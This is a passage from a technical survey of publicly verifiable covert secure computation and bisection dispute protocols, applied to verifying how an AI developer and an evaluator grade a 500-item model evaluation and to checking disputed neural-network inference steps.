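The signature covers *b* to stop the trick described earlier, in which a cheater gives the same harmless reply to every challenge. Otherwise, the developer could rig copy 2 and put an honest opening of copies 1 and 3 into all three slots, and the judge couldn't tell that the evaluator had asked for copies 2 and 3.

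Signing each reply and putting the signed replies into an ordinary transfer isn't enough either. The developer could attach valid signatures to harmless replies and garbage to an incriminating one, so an evaluator who received the incriminating reply would have no valid signature for it. The evaluator needs to know that both replies carry valid signatures, even though it sees only one of them.

Asharov and Orlandi achieve this with a single signature. The sender signs the whole exchange, including $(g, h)$ and both encrypted messages. To prove what it received, the receiver shows the judge the signed exchange and *r*. The judge finds *b* by checking which of the two published pairs gives $(g, h)$ when raised to the power *r*, then uses *r* to decrypt $m_b$, while the other message stays encrypted.

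The conference version of this construction had a technical problem, which the later full version fixes. The problem affected only the part of the paper that builds signed transfer, and it most likely came from *r*. The conference version relies on ordinary unforgeability, which means that an attacker who obtains signatures on messages of its choice still can't forge a signature on a new message. But the signer normally picks all the random numbers that go into a signature, and here the receiver picks one of them, *r*. Ordinary unforgeability doesn't cover an attacker who can do that.

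### Guessing the answer key one bit at a time

Spot checks on the circuits don't prevent a *selective-failure attack*. Suppose the developer wants to learn a certain bit of the answer key. When it transfers the keys for that bit, it supplies the correct key for 0 and a random string in place of the key for 1. If the bit is 0, the evaluator gets a working key and notices nothing. If the bit is 1, the evaluator gets the random string and has to stop. The developer learns the bit by watching whether the evaluator stops. A public accusation would also reveal the bit to everyone else.

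The remedy is to split each bit of the answer key into *m* random *shares*. With *m* = 3, the evaluator tosses a coin for each of the first two shares and sets the third so that the XOR of all three equals the real bit. A 1 might become 0, 1, 0 or 1, 1, 1. The circuit takes the shares as inputs and XORs them to recover the bit. Any two shares are coin tosses, so the developer learns nothing about the real bit from a complaint involving only two. To learn the real bit, the developer has to tamper with all three, and its chance of doing so without the evaluator receiving a bad key is at most $2^{1-m}$, which is one in four here.

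### The protocol

The full protocol uses ℓ copies of the circuit. In the example of grading the 500 answers, ℓ = 3 and *m* = 3. Each answer from A to D takes two bits, so the evaluator's answer key has 1,000 bits.

1. The evaluator splits its 1,000 bits into 3,000 shares.
2. The developer chooses the wire keys for the evaluator's shares in all three copies. The parties run 3,000 signed transfers, one for each share, and in each of them the evaluator collects the matching keys for all three copies at once.
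3. The developer garbles three copies of the circuit, each with fresh random numbers, and sends them with a signature. It also sends signed commitments to the keys for its own input wires.
4. The evaluator secretly picks one copy to run, say copy 2.
5. In one more signed transfer, the developer offers three replies. Reply 2 contains all the secrets of copies 1 and 3, along with the keys for the developer's actual input in copy 2. The other replies follow the same pattern. The evaluator collects reply 2.
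6. The evaluator checks copies 1 and 3 completely. It also checks that the keys it collected in step 2 match the ones it now sees in those copies.
7. If anything is wrong, the evaluator runs Blame and publishes the certificate. Otherwise it runs copy 2 and gets the score.

The evaluator never gets all of a copy's secrets together with the keys for the developer's input in that copy, because it could then read the developer's answers.

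Each kind of cheating that the evaluator can detect in step 6 has its own certificate.

| What the developer did | What the certificate contains, besides signatures | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled the wrong circuit | The garbled copy and the random numbers supposedly used to make it | Whether those numbers give a correct garbling of the agreed circuit |
| Opened a commitment falsely | The commitment and the claimed opening | Whether the opening gives that commitment |
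| Supplied bad keys in step 2 | The garbled copy and two keys for one of its input gates | Whether the keys decrypt the gate |

The protocol provides accountability because the judge, after checking the signatures, repeats the evaluator's test and so reaches the same conclusion. The signatures provide defamation-freeness. An honest developer never signs a faulty circuit, a false opening or a bad key, so an evaluator would have to forge a signature to frame it. The evaluator also can't combine genuine signatures from different runs, because each one covers the parties, the run and the message's place in the run.

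All the certificates concern the developer, and Judgement never identifies the evaluator as a cheater, because an evaluator gains nothing by departing from the protocol in any way. But only the evaluator learns the score, and the protocol has no certificate to prove that an evaluator who gets 388 and announces 412 has lied.

A certificate that contains a garbled copy is also as large as the circuit. This is fine for grading but would be a problem for a larger computation, and later protocols shorten the certificates. Asharov and Orlandi thought that designers could add public verifiability to other covert protocols. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, gave general methods for building such protocols from ones with only semi-honest security.

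### How likely the evaluator is to catch a cheater

A developer who rigs one copy escapes if the evaluator happens to run that copy, which has probability 1/ℓ. The evaluator therefore catches it with probability 1 − 1/ℓ. For a selective-failure attack on a real bit, two things have to happen. The evaluator has to receive a bad key, which has probability at least $1 - 2^{1-m}$, and the bad key has to belong to a copy that the evaluator opens. Together these give the deterrence factor of the whole protocol:

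$$\varepsilon = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\ell}\right)\left(1 - 2^{1-m}\right)$$

With ℓ = 3 and *m* = 3, this is 2/3 × 3/4, or 50%.

Adding shares is efficient, because each one halves the chance of a lucky guess. Extra copies help less, and even with unlimited shares the evaluator needs more than 10 copies to raise ε, the chance of catching a cheater, above 90%, and more than 100 to raise it above 99%. Asharov and Orlandi describe their protocol as roughly 1/ε times slower than a semi-honest one, but by their formula the number of copies grows like 1/(1 − ε). The two expressions are equal at ε = 50% and diverge quickly above it.

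### How much deterrence is enough

Whether 50% deters anyone depends on what the developer stands to gain and lose. Let $U_h$ be the value to the developer of an honest run, $U_c$ the value of cheating successfully and $U_f$ the value of trying and failing, with $U_c > U_h > U_f$. A developer who cheats can expect

$$\varepsilon U_f + (1 - \varepsilon) U_c = U_c - \varepsilon (U_c - U_f)$$

Honesty pays better when this is less than $U_h$, which means

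$$\varepsilon > \frac{U_c - U_h}{U_c - U_f}$$

Public verifiability lowers the cheater's $U_f$ because everyone, not only the victim, learns of the attempt. Suppose an honest run is worth 0 to the developer and successful cheating is worth 10. The developer loses 2 if only the evaluator finds out about the cheating, but 30 if everyone does.

| Who finds out | Payoff when cheating fails | ε must exceed | Smallest protocol that achieves it |
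|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | −2 | 10/12, or 83% | 7 copies, 7 shares per bit |
| Everyone | −30 | 10/40, or 25% | 2 copies, 3 shares per bit |

At ε = 50%, a developer who fears only private discovery still gains 4 on average by cheating, while one who fears public exposure loses 10. Certificates therefore let the parties use a much more efficient protocol, and Asharov and Orlandi expect the improvement in efficiency to outweigh the small overhead of the extra signatures.

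The argument depends on its numbers, and Asharov and Orlandi offer no measurements. They believe that public humiliation or legal consequences would hurt far more than one partner's distrust. That is plausible for a company that needs customers, but less clear for a government whose allies would stand by it regardless of the certificate, since its public penalty might be little worse than the private one. Deterrence also depends on how much the developer gains by cheating. If passing the evaluation unfairly were worth 1,000 to the developer instead of 10, a public penalty of 30 would deter it only if ε exceeded 97%, and the protocol would need at least 35 copies.

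## Later covert-security protocols: short certificates, committed inputs and undetected cheating

Asharov and Orlandi's protocol needs 3,000 signed transfers to grade 500 answers, and each one uses slow public-key operations. Ordinary oblivious transfer has a shortcut called *transfer extension*, in which the parties carry out a few transfers with public-key operations, then use fast symmetric ciphers to produce millions more from them. In *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free*, Kolesnikov and Malozemoff (2015) designed the first version of signed transfer that works with this shortcut. Compared with the best covert protocol of the time without public verifiability, theirs added only four signatures and some extra data in the transfers.

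Certificates were still large in 2018, when Hong, Katz and colleagues, in *Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, put them at 16 bytes or more per gate, or at least 16 megabytes for a circuit of a million gates. They knew of no implementation of any of these protocols. They built one that needs no signed transfers and produces 354-byte certificates regardless of circuit size.

### One seed per copy

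The method is called *derandomization*. A computer can generate all the random numbers in a garbled circuit from one short seed. If the developer has to derive every random choice in copy 1 from seed 1, anyone who has seed 1 can work out exactly what an honest developer would have sent in copy 1.

Two copies are enough for ε = 50%. In the grading example, the protocol goes like this:

1. The evaluator picks a seed of its own for each copy and sends the developer commitments to these seeds.
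2. The developer picks a seed and a random password for each copy. Through ordinary oblivious transfer, the evaluator collects the seed for the copy it wants to check, say copy 1, and the password for the copy it wants to run, copy 2.
3. The developer garbles both copies, and the evaluator collects its wire keys by oblivious transfer. It enters its real answer key in copy 2 and zeros in copy 1.
4. The developer commits to both garbled circuits. It then signs a record of each copy, which includes the evaluator's commitment from step 1.
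5. The evaluator recomputes copy 1 from the developer's seed. If anything differs, it publishes a certificate.
6. Otherwise, the evaluator reveals which copy it checked and shows the password for copy 2. The developer sends garbled copy 2 with the keys for its own answers, and the evaluator runs it.

The password proves that the evaluator doesn't have seed 2, which would let it read the developer's answers.

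As with signed transfer, the developer can't destroy the evidence by quitting, because it signs both records before it finds out which copy the evaluator checked.

Entering zeros in the checked copy keeps the answer key out of any certificate. It also removes the need to split each bit into shares. If the developer supplies a bad wire key in copy 1, the evaluator finds it by recomputing the transfer, whatever the real answer key says. The deterrence factor with ℓ copies is therefore simply

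$$\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{\ell}$$

The older protocol needed three copies and three times as many input bits to reach ε = 50%. At that level, Hong and colleagues measured their own protocol's overhead at 20–40% over the best semi-honest protocols based on garbled circuits, depending on the circuit and the network. With eight copies (ε = 87.5%), their program computed a SHA-256 hash over a local network in 71 milliseconds, compared with 38 for a semi-honest protocol and 612 for one with full security against malicious opponents.

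### What the judge does with 354 bytes

The certificate contains the signed record of the disputed copy and the evaluator's seed for that copy. The judge recovers the developer's seed by replaying the evaluator's side of step 2 against the recorded messages. With both seeds, the judge recomputes what two honest parties would have sent in steps 3 and 4. The developer is guilty if its commitment to the garbled circuit is wrong, or if the first message that differs from the recomputed ones came from the developer. If the evaluator deviated first, the judge dismisses the charge.

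The evaluator's commitments in step 1 prevent it from framing the developer. Without them, the evaluator could look for a different seed after the run that makes the developer's honest replies seem wrong, or claim to have sent different messages. The developer's signature covers the evaluator's commitment, so the judge accepts only the seed that the evaluator chose in advance, and that seed determines what the evaluator should have sent.

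The certificate is short, but checking it can take a lot of work because the judge has to garble the whole disputed copy again. That is easy for a grading circuit, but for a very large computation, a judge would rather recompute a single step, which requires a different kind of protocol. The judge also has to know which circuit the parties agreed on. Hong and colleagues suggest describing it in a few lines of code or giving its number in a list of standard circuits. In an evaluation, the signed agreement on scope could include that description.

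### General methods and time-lock puzzles

Garbled circuits suit this approach because the developer can prepare them before anyone enters a secret. Other kinds of secure computation use the parties' secrets from the start, so opening a copy for inspection would reveal them. Damgård and colleagues avoid this by having each party split its input into shares, one for each of several imaginary participants, and play all of those participants itself. The other party secretly picks some of the participants and checks everything they do. If the evaluator checks 5 of the developer's 10 participants, it catches cheating with a probability of at least 50%, and the 5 shares it sees reveal nothing about the developer's input.

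Adding a third party, such as a neutral data centre, can make cheating harder to catch. If each party secretly chooses which copies to inspect, each can check only a few, because at least one copy must stay unopened. With 10 copies and 3 parties, ε falls from 90% to about 30%.

Faust, Hazay and colleagues, in *Generic Compiler for Publicly Verifiable Covert Multi-Party Computation*, restored the chance of catching a cheater to 90% by having the parties toss a shared coin that selects one unopened copy for everyone. A cheater who saw the result could still quit before the others had any evidence, so the parties hide the coin and the seeds in a *time-lock puzzle*. Solving it takes a fixed number of computing steps that must be done one after another, so using more computers doesn't speed it up. By the time anyone can read the coin, quitting no longer prevents proof, because the honest parties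 can solve the puzzle and produce a certificate without the cheater's help. The puzzle has to last for only two rounds of messages, but it requires a one-time setup that produces a large number whose factors nobody knows.

*Multiparty Computation with Covert Security and Public Verifiability* (Scholl, Simkin and Siniscalchi, 2022) presents protocols in which the parties make their own puzzles and solve them only if there is a dispute. At ε = 2/3, the result is roughly three times slower than a semi-honest protocol. The paper also describes how an honest party can look guilty when three parties are involved. If a cheater sends the data centre a malformed message, the data centre's honest reply to the evaluator may be wrong too. The publicly verifiable protocols don't identify a party that stops responding. Proving to outsiders that somebody did not send a message seems to require publishing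 the entire transcript.

*Efficient Compiler to Covert Security with Public Verifiability for Honest Majority MPC* (Attema, Dunning and colleagues, 2022) avoids puzzles and reports overhead orders of magnitude lower. Its method needs at least three parties, most of them honest, so two rivals would have to agree on a third party that neither expects to side with the other.

### Tying the committed input to the one used

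A developer can follow every step of these protocols and still enter the wrong answers. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* considers a company that has a model certified as fair and then uses a different one. In the paper's experiment, changing one parameter of a fair model made it more accurate but no longer fair.

The circuit could hash the developer's input as well, so that the evaluator can compare the hash with the published commitment. The standard hash function SHA-3 takes about 35 AND gates per input bit. For a small model with a billion 8-bit weights, this check alone would take about 280 billion AND gates.

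The paper's alternative is an *indexed hash function*, which takes about half an AND gate per bit for large inputs. It cuts the input into blocks and reduces each block to one bit with the help of a random-looking string called a mask. Take the 4-bit block 1011 and the mask 0100:

- XORing the block with the mask gives 1111.
- ANDing neighbouring bits gives 1 and 1.
- XORing those two bits gives 0.

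If the developer changes the block to 1010, the same steps give 1110, then 1 and 0, then 1. This differs from the original result, so this mask exposes the change. The mask 0110 would not, because both blocks would then give 1. In general, about half of all masks expose any given change, and the developer doesn't know which mask the evaluator will use. An ordinary hash function then hashes the resulting bits, which are far fewer than the input bits.

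Before the run, the developer computes this hash under each of 34,080 numbered masks and signs the list, which is about a megabyte. During the run, the evaluator enters one of the numbers, and the circuit hashes the developer's actual input under that mask. The developer signs a commitment to the result without seeing which number the evaluator chose. If the result doesn't match the signed list, the two signatures together prove that the developer changed its input.

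With these settings, the evaluator has a 3/8 chance of catching a developer who swaps the weights. The guaranteed chance drops to 3/16 if the developer also made the list dishonestly, since it could fill part of the list with hashes of one model and part with hashes of another. Both figures are too low to protect a single important evaluation well. The paper gives a way to raise the probability almost to 1, but for inputs of practical size this method isn't yet faster than existing hash functions.

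The better choice depends on the size of the input. For about 16,000 bits, the indexed hash took 0.07 seconds and SHA-3 took 0.57. The developer's 500 answers take up only 1,000 bits, so SHA-3, which exposes any swap, is fast enough. For about a billion bits, the indexed hash took ten minutes, and SHA-3 would take an estimated ten hours. Even with the indexed hash, checking a billion 8-bit weights would take over an hour and checking a trillion would take about 50 days, not counting the time to run the model.

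### What a successful cheater learns

At ε = 90%, one cheating attempt in ten succeeds, and the developer may then learn the entire answer key and choose its own score. As in the older protocol, raising ε from 90% to 99% takes ten times as many copies, and 99.9% takes 1,000 copies. This is manageable for grading, because a thousand copies of the grading circuit contain about 4 million gates, which an ordinary computer can garble in seconds. For a circuit with billions of gates, ten times the work is a serious obstacle.

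*Robust Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, by Liu, Lai and colleagues, instead reduces what a successful cheater gains. It uses *dual execution*, in which the parties do the computation twice, once with a circuit the developer garbles for the evaluator to run and once with a circuit the evaluator garbles for the developer to run. The parties then test whether the two results are equal, without revealing anything else. A dishonest developer can rig only the circuit it garbles.

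The developer can still learn one bit. Suppose it rigs its circuit to give the correct score if the answer to item 203 is "C" and nonsense otherwise. The equality test then passes only if the answer is "C", so the developer learns from the result whether it is. The evaluator always gets either the correct score or a warning that the developer cheated. The warning comes without a certificate, so the evaluator again knows about the cheating but cannot prove it.

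Running Hong and colleagues' protocol in both directions would double the work. Liu and colleagues avoid most of the extra work by having the parties share seeds. For ε = 90%, the parties create 11 seeds together, and each secretly learns all but one. Suppose the developer is missing seed 4 and the evaluator is missing seed 9. They have the other nine in common, so each can check nine of the other's circuits against circuits it has already garbled itself. The evaluator then runs the developer's circuit 9, and the developer runs the evaluator's circuit 4. Because learning which seed a party is missing would reveal which circuits it can check, the parties hide their commitments in time-lock puzzles until both have signed.

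This takes only two more circuit operations than the earlier protocol. The 99% row extends the published figures with the same formula.

| ε | Circuits garbled or run, Hong and colleagues | Circuits garbled or run, Liu and colleagues | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 12 | 20% |
| 90% | 20 | 22 | 10% |
| 95% | 40 | 42 | 5% |
| 99% | 200 | 202 | 1% |

The remaining leak is very small compared with the 1,000-bit answer key. At ε = 90%, a developer who cheats repeatedly until the evaluator gets a certificate will learn, on average, at most a ninth of a bit. The chance that it learns three bits before then is at most one in a thousand.

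### Is a deterrent enough to protect weights?

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) assumes a covert opponent. Its setting is AI governance between parties with little trust in each other, where the concern is false claims about which computation a server ran. The assumption makes sense there because the parties can rerun the evaluation once the evaluator has proved that the score was wrong. Rerunning it doesn't undo the theft of a secret. The evaluator can replace stolen test items at some expense, but the developer can't take back weights that a rival has copied.

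It therefore matters who garbles the circuit. In Hong and colleagues' protocol, only the garbling party can cheat, so its own secrets are fully protected, while the other party's secrets depend on the deterrent. If the developer garbles, the weights are safe but the test items are at risk. If the evaluator garbles at ε = 90%, it has a one-in-ten chance of stealing the weights undetected. By the deterrence inequality, weights worth far more than any penalty would require an ε very close to 1. In dual execution, both parties garble, so the evaluator can attack the weights, but only for one bit at a time.

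Full security against malicious opponents also has much less overhead than it did in 2012. *Actively secure half gates with minimum overhead* (2025) describes a fully secure protocol that sends 261 bits per AND gate in one direction, compared with 256 for the usual semi-honest method. For an irreplaceable secret, full security seems a better choice than a deterrent. If the other side tries to cheat and the run stops, the honest party gets no certificate, but it hasn't lost its secret.

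Deterrence suits zero-knowledge proofs better. A prover who cheats undetected gets a false statement accepted but steals no secret, because the verifier has none in the protocol. *Zero-Knowledge Protocols with PVC Security* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to proofs in which the verifier's challenge is a single coin toss, as in the example of Ana's two balls. Ordinary protocols repeat the toss until a lie is practically certain to fail. Settling for a 15 in 16 chance of catching a liar (ε = 93.75%) reduced the resources needed to around 20% of the original protocol's. A false proof would then get through once in 16 attempts, but each failed attempt would leave the verifier with a certificate.

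### Garbling one step of a large model

The evaluator would ideally put the whole evaluation into a garbled circuit, so that the developer couldn't replace the model's answer "B" with "C" before grading. The earlier estimate for a small model was already about three terabytes per word or word fragment, which is called a token. Suppose a large model does $10^{12}$ multiplications per token. Allow about 300 AND gates for each multiplication, including adding the result to a running total. The usual garbling method now takes two 16-byte ciphertexts per AND gate, so one token requires

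$$10^{12} \times 300 \times 32 \text{ bytes} \approx 10^{16} \text{ bytes}$$

or about 10 petabytes. Sending that over a 10-gigabit connection would take about three months. Even if each of the 500 answers were a single token, and reading the questions cost nothing, the total would be about 5 exabytes.

Newer garbling methods use much less data but far more computation. *Garbled Circuits with 1 Bit per Gate* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) reduced the data to about one bit per gate. *A Unified Framework for Succinct Garbling from Homomorphic Secret Sharing* (Ishai, Li and Lin, 2025) also reached one bit per gate by another route, with algorithms it describes as much slower than the usual ones. *BitGC Made (More) Efficient* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made the approach more practical at 5 bits per AND gate. It reports garbling a circuit for the AES cipher, with about 6,400 AND gates, into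 4 kilobytes in two minutes on one processor core. This method would shrink the 10 petabytes to about 190 terabytes, but at the same speed, garbling the computation for one token of the large model would take one core roughly 180,000 years.

Protocols designed for language models would exchange much less data. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) projects 18 to 58 gigabytes per token for a model with 70 billion weights, compared with about 670 terabytes by the garbled-circuit estimate above. The fastest protocol would take about two minutes per token and the slowest several hours. With the fastest, 500 one-token answers would take about 17 hours, which might be tolerable for an important evaluation. However, these protocols don't all offer the same security, and checking extra copies to obtain certificates would multiply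 the work.

Covert protocols with certificates are therefore practical for the small computations around a large model, but not yet for running the model itself. They can grade the 500 answers, check that the developer entered the answers it had committed to, and reveal only whether the score reached 400.

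## Reducing a dispute to one step the judge can recompute

Hong and colleagues' judge recomputes a whole disputed copy, which is infeasible for a run of a large model. The judge can do less work if both parties have carried out the same computation and got different results. If they started from the same point, their records must differ at some first step, and the judge only has to find that step and recompute it.

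### Searching for the first difference

Suppose two parties each run a 16-step computation. After every step, each party saves the state of its machine (everything in its memory), and it commits to the fingerprints of these states. The parties agree on state 0 and disagree on state 16. The judge asks both for the fingerprint of state 8. If the fingerprints match, the disagreement arose later, and the judge asks about state 12. If they differ, it arose earlier, and the judge asks about state 4. After four questions, the judge might know that the parties agree on state 10 and disagree on state 11. One of them then hands over state 10. The judge checks it against the agreed fingerprint, carries out step 11 and sees whose state 11 is right.

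Computer scientists call this search *bisection*. Each question halves the stretch in dispute, so a computation of $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion, takes 40 rounds. Each party sends 40 fingerprints, totaling 1,280 bytes. If the fingerprint of a state is the root of a Merkle tree over the machine's memory, a party can disclose just the few values that the disputed step uses at the end, rather than the whole state.

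Lying during the search doesn't help. Suppose the evaluator is honest and the developer isn't. If the developer's answer about a midpoint matches the evaluator's, the search moves to the later half. Otherwise, it moves to the earlier half. Either way, the last state they agree on is correct, and the developer ends up defending a false result for a single step.

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) used this method for a client with a weak computer who gives the same job to several servers. Under this arrangement, called *refereed delegation*, the client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The paper's prototype handled ordinary Windows programs. The guarantee fails if every server lies, so a judge facing two dishonest rivals would expose one and might uphold the other's false result.

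### Deposits and a judge who checks one message

*Financially Backed Covert Security* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2022) applies bisection to the covert protocols of the previous two sections. The parties it covers are known only by a digital identity, so they could escape the consequences of a certificate of cheating by taking a new name. Each party therefore pays a deposit before the run, and a proven cheater loses it. The judge is a *smart contract*, a program that holds the deposits and runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. Every instruction it carries out costs a fee, measured in units called gas, so having it repeat a whole protocol would be too expensive.

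The solution uses seeds that fix all of a party's random choices, so the message the developer sends in round 8 depends only on its state after round 7 and the messages it has just received. Each party sends out a fingerprint of its state after every round and signs the root of a Merkle tree over these fingerprints. To accuse the developer, the evaluator submits the earlier state and the incoming messages, and the contract recomputes one message. A further search can narrow the dispute to one gate.

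Faust and colleagues distinguish three classes of protocol by what the parties keep secret and what they can all see:

- **No secret inputs, shared fingerprints.** Every party holds fingerprints of all messages. The accuser can submit a complete certificate, and the accused doesn't need to reply.
- **Secret inputs, shared messages.** Every party holds the messages themselves, encrypted where necessary. The certificate again needs no reply.
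- **No secret inputs, private messages.** Each party holds only the messages addressed to it, so an accuser can't prove what the accused had received from others. The two must first bisect the history of messages in front of the judge.

Grading the 500 answers involves secret inputs. But when there are only two parties, each sees every message, so the evaluator could submit a certificate without the developer's help.

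When the judge does need replies, a party that misses a deadline loses its deposit. Earlier protocols couldn't punish silence, but this one can because the judge itself is waiting for the reply. A long power cut could make an honest party lose its deposit, so the deadlines have to be generous.

In tests on a local copy of the Ethereum blockchain, an honest run with three parties used 533,000 gas, about $71 at August 2021 prices. The most expensive kind of dispute used 1.78 million gas when each party's work in a round was 10 gates, and 6.18 million gas, or $828, when it was a trillion gates. A 100-billion-fold increase in work therefore raised the cost about three and a half times. Faust and colleagues think an earlier two-party protocol by Zhu, Ding and Huang is cheaper for a dispute over a single garbled circuit.

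They did not work out how large the deposits should be, as Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, points out. With the earlier numbers, where honesty is worth 0 to the developer and successful cheating 10, a deposit *D* deters cheating if

$$\varepsilon D > (1 - \varepsilon) \times 10$$

so *D* must exceed 10 at ε = 50%, and 30 at ε = 25%. Schwartzbach proves a more general result, in which a payment proportional to 1 + δ/ε is enough to secure a margin of δ in favour of honesty. The proof assumes that the parties can put a price on every outcome. Economists have studied deposits as a way to enforce environmental treaties, so the idea isn't absurd for states, but it is hard to name a sum that a government would value above a rival's model weights.

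### Disputes over a neural network

A neural network's program is a graph of *operators*, each of which turns some arrays of numbers into another array. Matrix multiplication is the most common. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a dispute protocol built around these operators, mainly for training. The judge finds the training step at which the parties' records diverge, then the first operator within that step at which they diverge. If the dispute were about a model's answer, the judge would find the first token at which the records diverge, then the first such operator in computing that token.

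The judge then faces one of three situations:

1. The parties describe different operators or connections. The judge compares both with the model they agreed on.
2. They used different inputs. Each must supply a Merkle proof that its input comes from the committed weights or from an earlier result that both accept.
3. They used the same inputs and got different outputs. The judge recomputes the operator.

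Only the last of these takes much computing, and Arun and colleagues estimate that it needs a hundredth of the resources required to run the model. The parties do most of the computing, since at least two of them have to do the full computation. That is still far less work than producing a cryptographic proof of the whole run, which Arun and colleagues estimate would take at least 10,000 times the original work.

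Others divide the model differently. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) searches over the layers of the model and then over the matrix multiplications inside the disputed layer. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, go down to a single neuron. The judge receives the values $a_i$ that feed into neuron *j* and the weights $w_{ij}$ on those connections, and checks that

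$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

where φ is a fixed function that the network applies to every such sum. A pocket calculator could do it, given patience.

### When honest machines disagree

All of this assumes that two honest parties get identical results, but on ordinary hardware they often don't. Computers store most numbers in a model in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If the machine adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

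The graphics chips (GPUs) that run AI models split a long sum among many parallel threads, and different chips split it differently. This can change how the result is rounded, so two honest parties can end up with different fingerprints. Bisection would lead the judge to the first harmless rounding difference. The judge would then convict the honest party whose chip was less like the judge's own, which would violate defamation-freeness.

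One remedy is to fix the order of the additions, as Arun and colleagues did in RepOps, a library of reproducible operators. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum, so the chip may compute the entries in any order, but it must add the terms within each entry in a set sequence. The results then match bit for bit on different chips. On one high-end GPU, this made a Llama model with 8 billion weights take 98% longer to answer. The library also handled only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per party, while large models use shorter numbers and many GPUs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, discussed earlier, aims for exact checks without the slowdown.

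The other remedy is to agree on how much difference to tolerate. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses two limits for each operator. One is a worst-case limit derived from the rounding rules. The other is much tighter, and is set at three times the difference measured between runs of the model on four types of GPU. The tighter limit guides the search, which took 11 to 13 steps for the models tested. If the disputed output falls outside the worst-case limit, the accused loses. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the output is within the tighter limit.

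A cheater could try to change the model's answer by altering many operators slightly, keeping each change within the tolerance. When Yao and colleagues tried such attacks, none succeeded under the tighter limits, and a thousand honest runs triggered no false disputes. Under the worst-case limits, up to 2.4% of attacks on an 8-billion-weight model succeeded. If that rate carried over to the evaluation, a developer could change about a dozen of the 500 answers, enough to turn 410 into 398. The tighter limits look much safer, although these tests don't rule out a better attack.

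If the model gives "B" and "C" almost equal scores, a permitted rounding difference can change which letter it prints. Yao and colleagues suggest committing in advance to a tie-break, such as alphabetical order. This should settle most cases, but two honestly run machines could still give different results on whether the gap was small enough to count as a tie.

### What the last step reveals

The judge in these protocols sees the disputed step unencrypted. Suppose the step multiplies 8,192 values by a matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 weights. The judge needs all 67 million weights, or 134 megabytes at 16 bits each. Narrowing the dispute to one neuron reduces this to 8,192 weights, or 16 kilobytes. That is a tiny part of a large model, but a party that could raise disputes freely could collect the whole matrix one neuron at a time. The 8,192 values fed into the step are also sensitive, because they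 depend on the test item. If a committee voted on the dispute, several more people would see all this.

The fingerprints exchanged during the search can also leak information, just as a plain hash of a one-letter answer does. To prevent this, the parties have to mix in the same random numbers, or the fingerprints of identical states won't match. They could derive the numbers from a seed that they share and the judge doesn't have.

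Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust's *FairSwap* (2018) describes a protocol for selling files in which a smart contract holds the buyer's money and judges any dispute. The seller sends the encrypted file and the result of every step in an agreed check of its contents, and commits to all of it with a Merkle root. If the file is wrong, the buyer decrypts the sequence, finds a step whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, and sends the contract that fragment with its Merkle proofs. This *proof of misbehaviour* is short and easy to check, but anyone who reads the blockchain can read the fragment.

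*Privacy-preserving FairSwap* (Avizheh, Haffey and Safavi-Naini, 2022) describes how a dishonest buyer can exploit this. After receiving a correct file, the buyer demands a discount and threatens to file a complaint if the seller refuses. The complaint would fail, but it would still publish a part of the file that the buyer chooses. An evaluator could pressure a developer in the same way, by threatening to dispute the layer the developer most wants to keep secret.

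Their remedy splits every value in the computation into random shares. If the judge will see ℓ values, each value becomes 2ℓ + 1 shares, and the shares in the proof look random. The buyer and seller generate the shares from a common seed, so this hides the file from the judge and the public but not from the other party. That is fine in a sale, since the buyer has paid for the file, but rivals in an evaluation also have to keep their secrets from each other.

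A zero-knowledge proof of the disputed step would hide the numbers from everyone. The parties already have commitments to the step's inputs, weights and output. The honest party proves that the committed inputs and weights give its committed output, and the judge learns only who is right. Anchuri and colleagues, whose protocols reveal the values, suggest adding zero-knowledge proofs where the model is confidential. *TAO* already has the accused prove that its output lies within the worst-case limit, so adapting it would mean making that proof zero-knowledge.

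Proving one step is practical, even though proving a whole run of a large model takes a great deal of computing. The matrix step above has 67 million multiplications, against about $10^{12}$ for a full token in the large model considered earlier. Even at 10,000 times the normal work, proving the step would take less computing than producing one token. Rivals should prefer the proof to the fragment. The proof takes more computing per dispute, but disputes should be rare, and a party that provokes one learns no secrets from the proof.

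### Both parties must be able to run the computation

The harder problem comes before the last step, because a party needs its own state 8 to answer the judge's question about it. Anchuri and colleagues assume that both sides know the whole model, and Arun and colleagues give even the judge access to the starting weights and the data. Yao and colleagues limit their method to cases where someone can rerun the model, such as open models or regulated settings with authorised verifiers. In the 500-item evaluation, the evaluator doesn't have W and the developer doesn't have the items. If the developer reports "C" for item 203, the evaluator has no record of its own to compare with the developer's.

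Grading is an exception. A copy of the grading circuit opened for inspection doesn't contain the real answer key, so both parties can recompute all of it. With about 4,000 gates, 12 rounds would narrow a dispute to one gate.

For the model itself, the rivals would need a shared environment with two secure machines, one supplied by each. Both machines would load the encrypted weights and items, run the same program and commit to every state. The judge could then bisect the machines' records without either party seeing the other's secrets. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* also combines secure hardware with bisection, but its challengers rerun the model themselves, so they need the weights.

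Using two machines would let the judge catch one that produced a false answer. It would do less to protect secrets, because an owner who can break into its own machine to change the result can probably also read what the other side loaded onto it.

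## Zero-knowledge accusations built from the accuser's own secrets

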